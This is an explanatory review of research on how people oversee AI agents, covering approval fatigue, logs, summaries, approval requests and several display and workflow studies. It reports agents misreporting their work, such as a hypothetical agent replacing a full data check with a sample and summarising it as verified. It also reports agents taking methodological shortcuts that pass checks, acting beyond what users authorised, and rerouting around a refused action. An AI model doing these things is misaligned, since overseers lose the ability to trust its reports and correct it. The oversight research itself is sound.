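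A low rate of intervention can also mean that the agent needs less help. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But people may supervise less closely when there is more to follow. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Claude made these classifications, and the company could not see whether someone reviewed the work later.

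Later figures fit both readings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The approvals may reflect fatigue, but most of the actions are probably harmless, so a careful person would approve nearly all of them too. The rejected plans are better evidence that people choose where to focus, and they fit the effort that developers in the other studies put into planning. But someone can study a plan closely, approve it and then never check whether the agent follows it.

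The comparison between new and experienced users has another weakness. It includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published its study in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing than most to give an agent freedom from the start. If so, some of the difference comes from who keeps using the product rather than what they learn from it.

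Researchers would need to know when the agent made mistakes, as well as when people interrupted it, to tell selective monitoring from inattention. If experienced users are monitoring selectively, their interruptions should cluster around the mistakes that matter. A manager who stops the shop's agent at step 3 because copying is slow, but then doesn't notice the sample check at step 8, adds as much to the interruption rate as one who catches the problem.

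Anthropic has since changed the default that the February study relied on. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans have normally used software to check each action and block risky ones, unless the user has chosen another setting. A session without manual approvals is therefore no longer good evidence that the user decided to stop reviewing each action.

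## Why do logs, summaries and approval requests fall short?

Most agent interfaces store nearly everything an agent does but rarely show a fact next to the decision that depends on it. Some facts, such as an assumption the agent never mentioned, may not be on the screen at all. People using one research team's improved display became faster and more confident, but not clearly better at catching wrong answers.

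### What the screen shows

Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent can browse the web, run code and edit files, has most of the elements of current agent interfaces. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) used it to study how people check an agent's work. Before a run, the overseer sees the plan as a list of steps and can edit it. During the run, a trace describes each action, and short summaries cover groups of actions. A live view of the agent's browser appears next to the trace, and the system also saves screenshots of it. The agent asks for approval before an irreversible action, and finishes with an answer and a summary of how it got there.

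The table compares these elements with what an overseer has to track, from the user's goal and limits to the effects of the agent's next action.

| Element | What it shows | What the overseer still has to remember or work out | What it often omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan list | The intended steps, and perhaps which are done | The user's limits, and how the plan has changed | How the agent carried out each step, and what depends on it |
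| Scrolling trace | Actions and results in order | Which earlier entries matter now | Unstated assumptions, and things the agent should have done but didn't |
| Summary | The main actions and the result | Whether the details support it | Most individual actions |
| Screenshots | A page at one moment | What happened between the pictures | Anything off screen, including most changes to files and databases |
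| Approval request | The next action | Earlier steps and instructions that bear on it | The action's effects, and later steps that need what it removes |

Projection gets the least support. Only the plan list shows more than one action ahead, and it names the steps without giving their consequences. In the shop's migration, nothing on such a screen would show that the undo procedure at step 11 needs the table deleted at step 9.

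This comparison partly supports the claim by Mitchell and colleagues that current interfaces are not designed for the overseer's load. The goal, execution state and history are usually recorded somewhere, so the overseer doesn't have to memorize them. But the overseer does have to realize that an entry from two hours ago matters to the present decision, and then find it. Revised plans more clearly burden the overseer's memory. Several people who tried Magentic-UI wanted it to mark what had changed in a new plan, because otherwise they had to remember the old version to see the change.

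Links to sources have a similar weakness. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on checking the work of web agents, gives the example of an agent that sorts results by price and filters them by location. The agent's link may open the page without those settings, so the user has to repeat the search before checking the answer.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 Data & Society report, Passi and Singh offer an explanation for these gaps. They argue that effective oversight requires four things: knowing what the system can do, observing what it is doing, controlling how it works, and intervening in time when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button doesn't help much if the overseer can't tell when to press it. Yet in the systems they observed, builders concentrated on intervention and sometimes control. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a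 usable account of what the agent has done. They suggest the market also rewards agents that finish work smoothly over agents whose work is easy to inspect.

Passi and Singh base their report on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, interviews and earlier research. Their account of builders' motives is plausible, but they argue for it without testing it. It also isn't independent support for Mitchell and colleagues' paper, which Passi co-wrote.

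### A log can be too long to read and still be wrong

Builders can easily provide a complete log because the software produces it anyway. Passi and Singh describe a run of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on the question of which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer it, and the log came to 7,230 words. Reading the log at an average speed takes half an hour, which may be longer than finding the answer by hand.

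Reading every word wouldn't have been enough in the first of the three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Twelve employees of a large technology company, who knew about agents but hadn't used Magentic-UI, each ran three tasks at once:

- put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in an online shopping cart
- list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website
- work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

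The person and the agent together got 1 of 9 attempts wrong on the first task, 5 of 10 on the second and 10 of 12 on the third, not counting attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant read this and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two items, and the participant could have discovered the mistake only by looking there.

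Other errors didn't appear in the log because they were actions the agent failed to take. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent didn't scroll down to the appetizers section, although its heading was visible. An overseer reading the log can spot such an omission only if they already know what the agent should have done.

The agent's most common error on the aquarium task, made in six attempts, was estimating the child's ticket price when it couldn't find one. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington state, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent raised the question and the other because they happened to be watching then.

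The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these errors a better display would have prevented. Some participants also saw a problem and let it pass. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said "I'm just gonna trust it". Another had five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was probably good enough. But one participant found it hard to go back to a run after not checking it immediately, and nine of the 12 complained that the text, plans or screenshots were too long, repetitive or hard to understand.

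### Three shorter displays

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways to shorten a trace that was too long. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A citation display gave a short written explanation, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. A specification display put less emphasis on the process and listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick next to each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

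Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether the agent's answers on finished tasks were correct. For each display they saw two wrong answers and one right one, and they could always open the full trace.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
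| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. The flowchart seems to have encouraged this. A box for "visit the official website" looks the same whether or not the agent read the page correctly, so an overseer can approve of every box and miss an error inside one of them. The specification display drew attention to the conditions the answer had to meet. It also showed what the agent could not find, and one participant ranked it first for that reason.

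These differences are tentative. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, and each display had its own set of tasks, so the specification display may have had errors that were easier to spot. It also took the longest to use. Some people found that it showed evidence without its context, and they went back to the full trace eight times with it, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation display.

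Participants ranked the original long trace last of all the displays for overall preference but first for helping them check an answer. They disliked reading it but thought they needed the detail.

The researchers made the three displays by hand and followed the trace even where it was false, so the specification display showed a tick for any requirement the trace described as complete. A display built this way can make an error easier to find when the trace contains evidence of it, but it repeats any false statement in the trace. For the shop manager, it might turn "check passed" into a green tick.

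### Faster and more confident, but not more accurate

For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification display with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had not found enough information, or a red cross if the agent had contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement took the person to the relevant line of the trace and the matching screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half the answers were wrong.

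The researchers report the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual results vary:

g = J × (new average − old average) / standard deviation.

J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate effects. When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one, with a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by 62 and multiplying by a J of 0.97 gives an effect size, g, of about −0.65. If the times follow a bell curve, the average time with the new display would be shorter than about 74% of the times with the old one. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

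| Measure | Old display | New display | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

With the old display, 35 of 48 judgements were correct, compared with 37 with the new one. The averages in the paper imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new display did not help them find more errors in this sample. The two extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer right answers. People were also more confident about the 11 wrong answers they accepted with the new display than about the 11 they accepted with the old one.

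A sample of 12 is too small to settle much, as the confidence intervals show. The interval for accuracy ranges from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so a better display of this kind might still improve accuracy. The interval for speed includes no effect, and the one for participants' confidence only just excludes it. The speed and confidence calculations also treat several answers from one person as if they came from different people, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. When 12 people each try both displays, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is roughly 0.9 standard deviations or more.

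Small studies are better for finding problems than for measuring them. If one person believes a false log, we know this can happen, but not how often.

The flat accuracy result is also uncertain because participants could use a web browser and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports that in a study of 20 people, a visual display of coding agents' traces did help people locate errors. The rise in confidence, if it holds up, is more worrying for an overseer, because people who feel sure of a wrong answer have little reason to look further. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the rows of green ticks contributed to this rise.

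### What a summary leaves out

These studies show a conflict that better layout may not resolve. A display detailed enough to reveal an error is often too long to read, and shortening it can remove that detail. In the shop's migration, the switch from a full check to a sample might take up one of the log's 80 lines. A five-line summary might reduce it to "verified the copied data", which is loosely true but omits that only a sample was checked.

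Summaries matter because many overseers read nothing else. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions in 5,851 real sessions. The average report referred to about one action in eleven. A language model given only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, even though it just had to get the types of action right, such as reading a file or running a command. Reports on sessions that later needed human correction were no more complete than the others, so an overseer couldn't use an incomplete report as a warning sign.

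The figure of one in eleven makes the reports sound worse than they are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched each claim to at most one action, so "I updated all the tests" counted once even if the agent had changed 12 files. With about 65 actions in an average session and fewer than four claims in an average report, most actions were bound to go unmatched. A good summary wouldn't list every file the agent opened anyway. The figure shows that an overseer can't reconstruct the run from the report, but not whether the missing actions were important.

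Another finding is more troubling for an overseer. The reports didn't generally resemble the agent's original plan more than its actual work, but they became more like the plan as the work departed from it. Suppose the shop manager remembers that step 8 is a full check and comes back to a report that closely matches the original plan. The report will seem to confirm that outdated memory in the kind of run where the manager most needs correcting.

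Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge whether the log supported the agents' claims, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 66 of these claims, but the human checker accepted only 36. They therefore drew no conclusion about how often such claims are false.

An overseer who sees only a true summary and a correct result can miss a bad method. Passi and Singh describe a test in which an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly, then averaged those values across the group. Instead it used one fly to represent the group. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked, and described the result as "numerically right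 but methodologically wrong". With different flies, the same method could have given a badly wrong answer.

The lead researcher on those tests also described a numbering error. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The resulting graph still looks plausible, so someone looking at a screenshot of it would miss the error unless they knew to check the numbering.

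These researchers were experts who reviewed the runs afterwards with time to spare. An overseer busy with other work has neither their expertise nor their time, and often decides based on something much shorter than a summary.

### One action without its history

An approval request typically shows the action the agent wants to take, which the overseer then approves or rejects. This works when the action is safe or dangerous in itself, but it works badly when the danger comes from what happened earlier. The shop's deletion, for example, would have been fine after a full check.

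Approval requests often don't make the action clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports and found 31 that involved uninformative requests, which showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but whoever approves it approves whatever code the file contains. The overseer would have to open the file to see what that code does, and nothing in the request prompts them to.

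Careful review at the end can't always make up for a hasty approval. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. If the shop's agent writes a flawless migration program and also deletes the old table, someone who reads only the program will find nothing wrong.

A refusal may not end the matter either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for an alternative when a person refuses a request. If the manager refuses to delete the old table, the agent might propose emptying it to save space. The manager then has to remember why the first request was unacceptable and recognize that the new one would do the same damage. Giving a reason with the refusal would help, but some interfaces make that awkward. Four participants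 in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval, instead of just accepting or rejecting the action.

### Approval fatigue

Repeated requests also make people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Claude Code users accepted 93% of its permission requests at that time, and Anthropic later put the figure at 97%.

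Most approval requests are harmless, so how people respond to one they should refuse is more informative. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

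The decline is consistent with approval fatigue. But about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in the session, so fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the problem. Some testers may not have understood the command, or may have been used to approving requests in their everyday work. Others may not have cared, because the code wasn't theirs and nothing they valued was at risk. Anthropic also doesn't say how it chose when the command would appear. If testers who clicked through requests quickly were more likely to see it late, the decline would partly reflect differences between people. Anthropic also published these results to support its decision to replace most manual approvals.

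Poor working memory can't be the main explanation for this result, because the command was dangerous in itself and nobody had to remember an earlier step to refuse it. The shop's deletion request is harder to judge, since it looks reasonable to anyone who has forgotten the original instruction. People who miss an obvious danger will presumably miss the problem with that request at least as often.

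Reviews of finished code show a weaker version of the same trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents (proposed changes to a program, reviewed before they become part of the code). Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes halved. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on the code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Approval of human-written changes to the same programs fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

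Yu and colleagues think habituation fits these figures best, but they did not measure the quality of the agents' code. If the code improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more of it and comment less. Even in the later period, most reviews ended without an approval, whereas people approved 93% of permission requests. People set time aside to review pull requests, but a permission request usually interrupts them while they are trying to do something else.

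A person who always clicks "allow" may not want the agent to have more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver work, as well as trust. Software that learned from these clicks could grant the agent permissions that the user never deliberately gave.

### Why developers want fewer requests

Fatigue is only one reason that agent companies and many of their users want fewer approval requests. When Claude Code asked before every file change and command, a user couldn't start a large task and walk away, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A long run would stop at the first request and wait. Such stops remove much of the benefit of an agent that can work for hours and prevent people from running several agents at once.

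Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who usually has three or four sessions open: "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time." He lets software approve the agent's actions in all his own coding. But when the agent reviews a colleague's pull request for him, he checks each comment or action himself, because a mistake there would affect other teams.

Too many requests can also lead people to give up on approval. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involved actions that the user had allowed the agent to take without asking. Some users accepted this risk because the alternative was answering hundreds of requests in a session. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off by August 2026. An interface that asks less often could make these users safer, because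 they would review some actions instead of none.

Anthropic responded by having a language model judge most of the actions that people used to approve. This model reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because those might lead it to a bad decision. In an early test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request hasn't necessarily given it permission to overwrite the earlier versions.

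These misses are relevant to human overseers because the model had the user's instructions in its input and didn't have to recall them. Deciding whether an earlier instruction covers a new action is hard even when every instruction is in view. If a screen displayed "keep the old table until a full check has passed" next to the deletion request, the manager wouldn't have to remember the instruction, but would still have to decide whether a sample of 1,000 records counts as a full check.

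Anthropic wrote that for someone who reviews every action carefully, handing the job to this model is arguably a step backwards. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, and the shop's deletion is such a change. The manager will probably read the request more carefully if it is the only one that afternoon than if it is the sixtieth, but the 59 earlier requests would also have given the manager some idea of what the agent was doing.

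## Which displays and working methods help?

Displays that show what a machine is doing, why, and what it expects to happen have helped people supervise simulated vehicles, usually without adding to their workload. The displays and working methods tested with language-model agents have a weaker record. Some show the agent's state, some reduce what the overseer has to track, and others make the overseer stop and think. Their effects on how people worked and how involved they felt were clearer than their effects on how well people understood or judged the agent's work.

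### Showing goals, reasons and expected results

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of what a machine should show its operator. They called it situation awareness-based agent transparency, and it applies Endsley's three levels to information about the agent:

- Goals and actions: what the agent is trying to achieve, its current state and what it plans to do.
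- Reasoning: why it chose this plan, including the limits it took into account.
- Projected outcomes: what it expects to happen, how uncertain it is and what could go wrong.

For the shop's deletion request, the first level would be "Next: delete the old customer table". The second might be "Reason: the sample check found no errors", and the third "After this, the undo procedure in step 11 will not work". The request the manager received contained the first level and a misleading part of the second.

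Joseph Mercado, Chen and colleagues tested the model in 2016. Participants directed several unmanned vehicles through 24 simulated missions, and for each mission an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. In every block of eight missions, the first choice was wrong three times because of outside information such as the commander's intent, so someone who always accepted it would have been right in 15 of the 24 missions. Each participant used three displays: one with basic information about the plans, one that added the agent's reasoning, and one that also added projections and uncertainty.

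People made better decisions as the display showed more information. They also trusted the agent more and found the system more usable. Their workload and response times did not detectably increase, though the extra information could have added work.

In 2022, Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir reviewed 17 experiments on transparency and found a similar but less consistent pattern. Transparency tended to improve awareness and performance, without adding workload, when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised several agents. The results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had integrated the extra information into the main display.

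### From vehicles to language models

Answering an approval request means responding to an agent's proposal, so the more favourable results are the relevant ones. But the information on a vehicle display usually comes from the same software that made the plan. If a route planner prefers one route because it is ten minutes shorter, the display can show those ten minutes, whereas a language model's stated reason is more text from the model and may not be why the model acted. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also cites a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which long reasoning traces could make people perform worse and judge their own performance poorly.

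Projection is harder to provide for an AI agent's plan than for a vehicle's route. Software can calculate when a vehicle will arrive from its speed and route, but nothing comparable predicts what a shop will lose when an agent deletes a database table. Someone would have to build a tool to predict the loss, or ask a language model and accept the risk of error. The vehicle experiments also presented compact decisions, one mission at a time, whereas the facts relevant to the shop's deletion are spread over two hours.

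Chen's first level probably carries over best, because ordinary software can read an agent's actions and results from the log without relying on the agent's account of them. Zhu and Cai similarly note that when an agent acts through a structured request to another program, that program can check the request, record it and return a definite result. It is much harder to check what an agent did by moving a mouse around a screen. Giving the agent structured tools would therefore make the display more reliable.

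*From Task to Intentionality Automation* (Simões-Marques, 2026) proposes replacing progress bars with a live map of the run. The map has four levels, from the person's purpose through the agent's plan and its tools down to the data and code. It adapts ecological interface design, a method developed for settings such as nuclear power plants that shows operators the constraints of the work. On the shop's map, the manager could start at "delete old table" and move up to "free storage space", or across to the undo procedure that depends on the table.

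Simões-Marques suggests that the map would help people work within the limits of memory by grouping complex data into chunks, but the paper doesn't test the design. A heading works as a chunk only for a reader who already knows what belongs under it, so the map would help a database engineer more than the shop manager.

### Editing the plan and approving each step

Involving overseers in planning and execution can also help, because it leaves them less to reconstruct later. Overseers who shape the plan should know what is in it, and those who approve each step should notice when one goes wrong.

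*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both ideas with 248 online participants. Each person worked through six simulated everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023. The researchers chose three tasks with flawed agent plans and three with correct ones. Some participants could edit the plan before the run, some could approve or correct each action during it, some could do both and some could do neither.

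The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5 and checked whether the final result was correct:

| Task | Agent's plan | Plan when people could edit it | Correct results, no involvement | Correct results, involved in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 82% |
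| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 22% |

Averaged over the six tasks, 54% of results were correct without human involvement and 56% with involvement in both stages, not a significant difference. Editing made the average plan slightly but significantly worse. It helped in the currency task, where the agent had put two transactions into one step but its software could carry out only one action per step. Splitting that step allowed the second transaction to go through. In the alarm task, people sometimes introduced errors when editing a correct plan.

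Approving each action clearly helped only with the trip task, where the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Even with approval, more than three-quarters of the results for that task were wrong.

Half of these tasks had plans already rated 5, the top score, so editing could make those plans worse but not better. A different mix of tasks would have changed the average. The participants were also working on tasks that weren't their own. The shop manager knows something the agent doesn't, that customers quote their old numbers, and an edit based on that knowledge could help far more than a stranger's edit to a currency plan.

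Involvement didn't improve people's judgement of when to trust the agent. In the currency task, between 73% and 89% of people in each group trusted the plan, although it almost always failed. He et al. report similar figures for the credit card task, but these are weaker evidence of misplaced trust. The "flawed" plan in that task led to a correct payment about three times in four, yet He et al. counted everyone who trusted it as mistaken.

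People who helped with planning reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and people who helped with execution reported more effort. Asking overseers to take part in everything therefore adds to their workload.

*Cocoa* (2024), by Feng, Pu and colleagues, describes a system that shows the plan in a shared document, where each step belongs to either the person or the agent. The person can rewrite steps, reassign them or work on the results while the agent is partway through the plan. In a lab study with 16 people, working on steps together with the agent made up 15.2% of activity, compared with 3.1% for the nearest equivalent in an ordinary chat.

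People edited 28 steps, reassigned 15, added 12 and deleted four, but accepted most of the agent's steps unchanged. This shows that people will use a shared plan when they have one. They may have accepted steps because the steps were right or because they didn't look closely, so the counts can't show whether people kept better track of the plan.

### Letting the agent learn when to ask

Hedwig, the coding agent whose makers surveyed developers about check-ins, is designed to ask for input only when its user would want it to. A developer can write strict rules in plain language, such as "never write to files under config/prod/", and separate software enforces them regardless of the language model's output. For other actions, a statistical model uses 13 features to estimate whether the developer would approve. These include the size of the change, how much of the program it could affect, whether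 it touches security and how often the developer has refused similar changes.

In the demonstration by Shukla and colleagues, Hedwig goes ahead silently when the score is above 0.90. Between 0.20 and 0.90 it goes ahead but lists the action for later inspection, and below 0.20 it stops and asks. Each approval or refusal adjusts the model. At the end of a session, the developer can see how many questions came from the rules and how many from the language model's uncertainty.

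The evaluation used invented developers. Hedwig learned from 20 decisions by a "cautious" developer, repeated three times, and then made 11 changes to a small program. Another AI model judged that four of these changes needed the developer's approval. Hedwig asked for approval of all four and of two others. Claude Code, given the same preferences in an instruction file, asked for approval of only two of the four and of no others. For a "permissive" developer, the judge decided that no questions were needed. Hedwig asked four and Claude Code asked none.

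Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is only an illustration, because each condition was run once and the two agents had different starting points. They argue that failing to ask a necessary question does more harm than asking an unnecessary one, which takes "two seconds of developer time". A developer can click an answer in two seconds, but needs longer to work out whether deleting a table is safe.

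Hedwig learns from approvals, so a tired developer who clicks "allow" out of habit would teach it to ask less often, just when more careful questions might help. Developers can withdraw trust from one topic without erasing the rest, but they have to notice the need. Hedwig also doesn't yet consider whether a change can be undone, which is the most important feature of the shop's deletion, so the manager would need a strict rule to be sure of seeing the deletion request.

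How often an agent should ask its overseer for confirmation remains unsettled. Shukla and colleagues cite a 48-person study by Zhou and colleagues in which 81% of people preferred checkpoints along the way to a single confirmation at the end. But people may prefer checkpoints even if these don't help them find errors.

### Using a wait of a minute or two

In a paper from October 2026, Pu and colleagues studied the short waits that occur while an agent works. They first interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes, though this tended to feel like wasted time, and 11 said they switched to other work. Nobody could predict how long a wait would last, and when the researchers had a language model predict it, the predictions weren't accurate enough to use.

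Sidecar is a second chat beside the main one. It reads the agent's work as it happens and lists choices the agent has made that the user never specified, such as a formula for how many dishes a party needs. It also suggests ideas to explore. The user can question Sidecar freely because it cannot change the agent's work, and nothing from it reaches the agent until the user passes it on.

Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did two tasks of about 15 minutes, one with Sidecar and one without. Half of them made short videos and half built small web tools. The typical wait was a little over a minute in both conditions. People spent 35% of their waiting time on other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. Their ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, were more mixed:

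| Statement | Median without Sidecar | Median with Sidecar | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| My attention drifted away from the task | 6.0 | 3.0 | Yes |
| I made progress while the agent worked | 2.0 | 5.0 | Yes |
| I felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 | Yes |
| I understood what the AI was doing | 4.5 | 5.0 | No |
| I noticed choices I had not asked for | 5.0 | 6.0 | No |

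Sidecar kept people on task, but the two ratings closest to situation awareness did not improve significantly. A study of 16 people could miss a moderate improvement, however. Six participants described catching an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. One realized from Sidecar's list what kind of game the agent was building and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same person had not understood what the agent was doing until they saw the finished screen. Pu and colleagues collected ratings, usage records and interviews but didn't ask factual questions about the run, so it is unknown whether people who felt more involved also knew more about what the agent had done.

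Mental demand doubled. Some of the added effort was useful thought about the task, but participants also had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing. One said new suggestions kept arriving before he had finished with the last one. A designer without a coding background had no use for decisions about algorithms and wanted to know where the agent had got its fonts and spacing. Many participants also paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code.

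The waits in this study were short, and five participants said they were interested partly because of the novelty. During the shop's two-hour migration, a running list of the agent's unrequested choices might be more useful, since it could include the switch from a full check to a sample. But the list would also be much longer, and the manager might be away when the important entry appeared.

### Making the overseer think

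Mitchell and colleagues group their proposed measures under six headings. They drew most of the measures from earlier research, much of it about other kinds of work. The table separates evidence about people overseeing agents from evidence about other kinds of work. It also includes studies of people overseeing agents that Mitchell and colleagues don't cite.

| Group | Example | Evidence from people overseeing agents | Borrowed evidence or argument |
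|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Record your own view before seeing the agent's | Approving each action helped with one task in six | Experiments on AI advice about meals |
| Decision design | Review related changes as one batch | Usage and preferences, but little on errors caught | Research on automation and attention |
| Behavioural monitoring | Plant a known error and see who catches it | A planted dangerous command, which few testers refused | Studies of ignored alerts in clinics |
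| Training and exercises | Regularly do the task without AI | Apparently none | Concern about fading skills in automated work |
| Workload and scheduling | Take breaks and rotate tasks | Apparently none | Flight simulations |
| Role design | Choose a reviewer who gains nothing from approval | Apparently none | Analyses of what effective oversight requires |

The best evidence for friction from outside agent supervision comes from a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, in which people received AI advice on reducing the carbohydrates in a meal. Some participants had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice or ask to see it, and they followed wrong advice less often than those who simply received the advice with an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this error most, so a company that relies on user satisfaction might remove the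 most effective ones.

Anyone can form an opinion about a plate of food before seeing the computer's, but a manager who is approving step 9 of 12 and has forgotten the run can't form a useful opinion about the table without looking something up. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest asking short questions at risky moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" This would suit the shop's deletion better, because the manager can then verify the answer ("that the check covered everything"). In a routine run, people would probably soon learn to type anything to dismiss the question.

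For rotation, Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy. As in Parasuraman's 1993 study, participants watched an automated engine monitor while doing two other tasks, but some also ran the engine task by hand for ten minutes. After the automation took over again, this group caught significantly more failures than people who had only watched. The shop manager could similarly merge a few duplicate records by hand before the agent merges the rest. Nobody seems to have tested whether this works with agents, and it is hardly practical for a step the manager doesn't know how to do.

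Dividing a long run between several people would keep each one fresh, but the second overseer would start without knowing what the agent did during the first shift. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in early for this reason. A tired overseer who remembers the instruction to keep the old table might be safer than a rested one who has never seen that instruction.

Behavioural monitoring measures how well people are overseeing, and helps only if somebody acts on the result. Mitchell and colleagues would look for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or for overseers who stop asking questions as the stakes rise. These signs are ambiguous, since experts also review quickly. The research on alerts also needs some adjustment, because doctors who receive too many alerts start to override the computer, while tired overseers seem to start agreeing with the agent.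 Mitchell and colleagues warn that behavioural monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of overseeing well.

Planting errors gives a clearer signal, because the employer knows what the overseer should have caught. Mitchell and colleagues propose a break, a rotation or retraining for overseers who miss a planted error. Anthropic's test with a dangerous command shows that overseers of agents can be measured this way, but it doesn't show that they oversee better afterwards.

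### Can better tools solve the problem?

Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the objection that overseers mainly need better tools, but they give two reasons why tools won't be enough.

Using AI may weaken the abilities people need to engage with an explanation. An explanation can also leave people with a first impression that they fail to revise. The research on Magentic-UI gives this some support, because an improved display left people more confident about wrong answers they had accepted. But this result came from a single session, so it can't show that using AI had weakened anyone's abilities.

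Their other reason, which concerns organizations, is that no interface can fully remove the fatigue of a long session or give people expertise they lack. The point about expertise is stronger. A tool can reduce fatigue considerably by asking fewer questions, but even with a perfect display of the shop's database, the overseer still has to understand why the old customer numbers matter.

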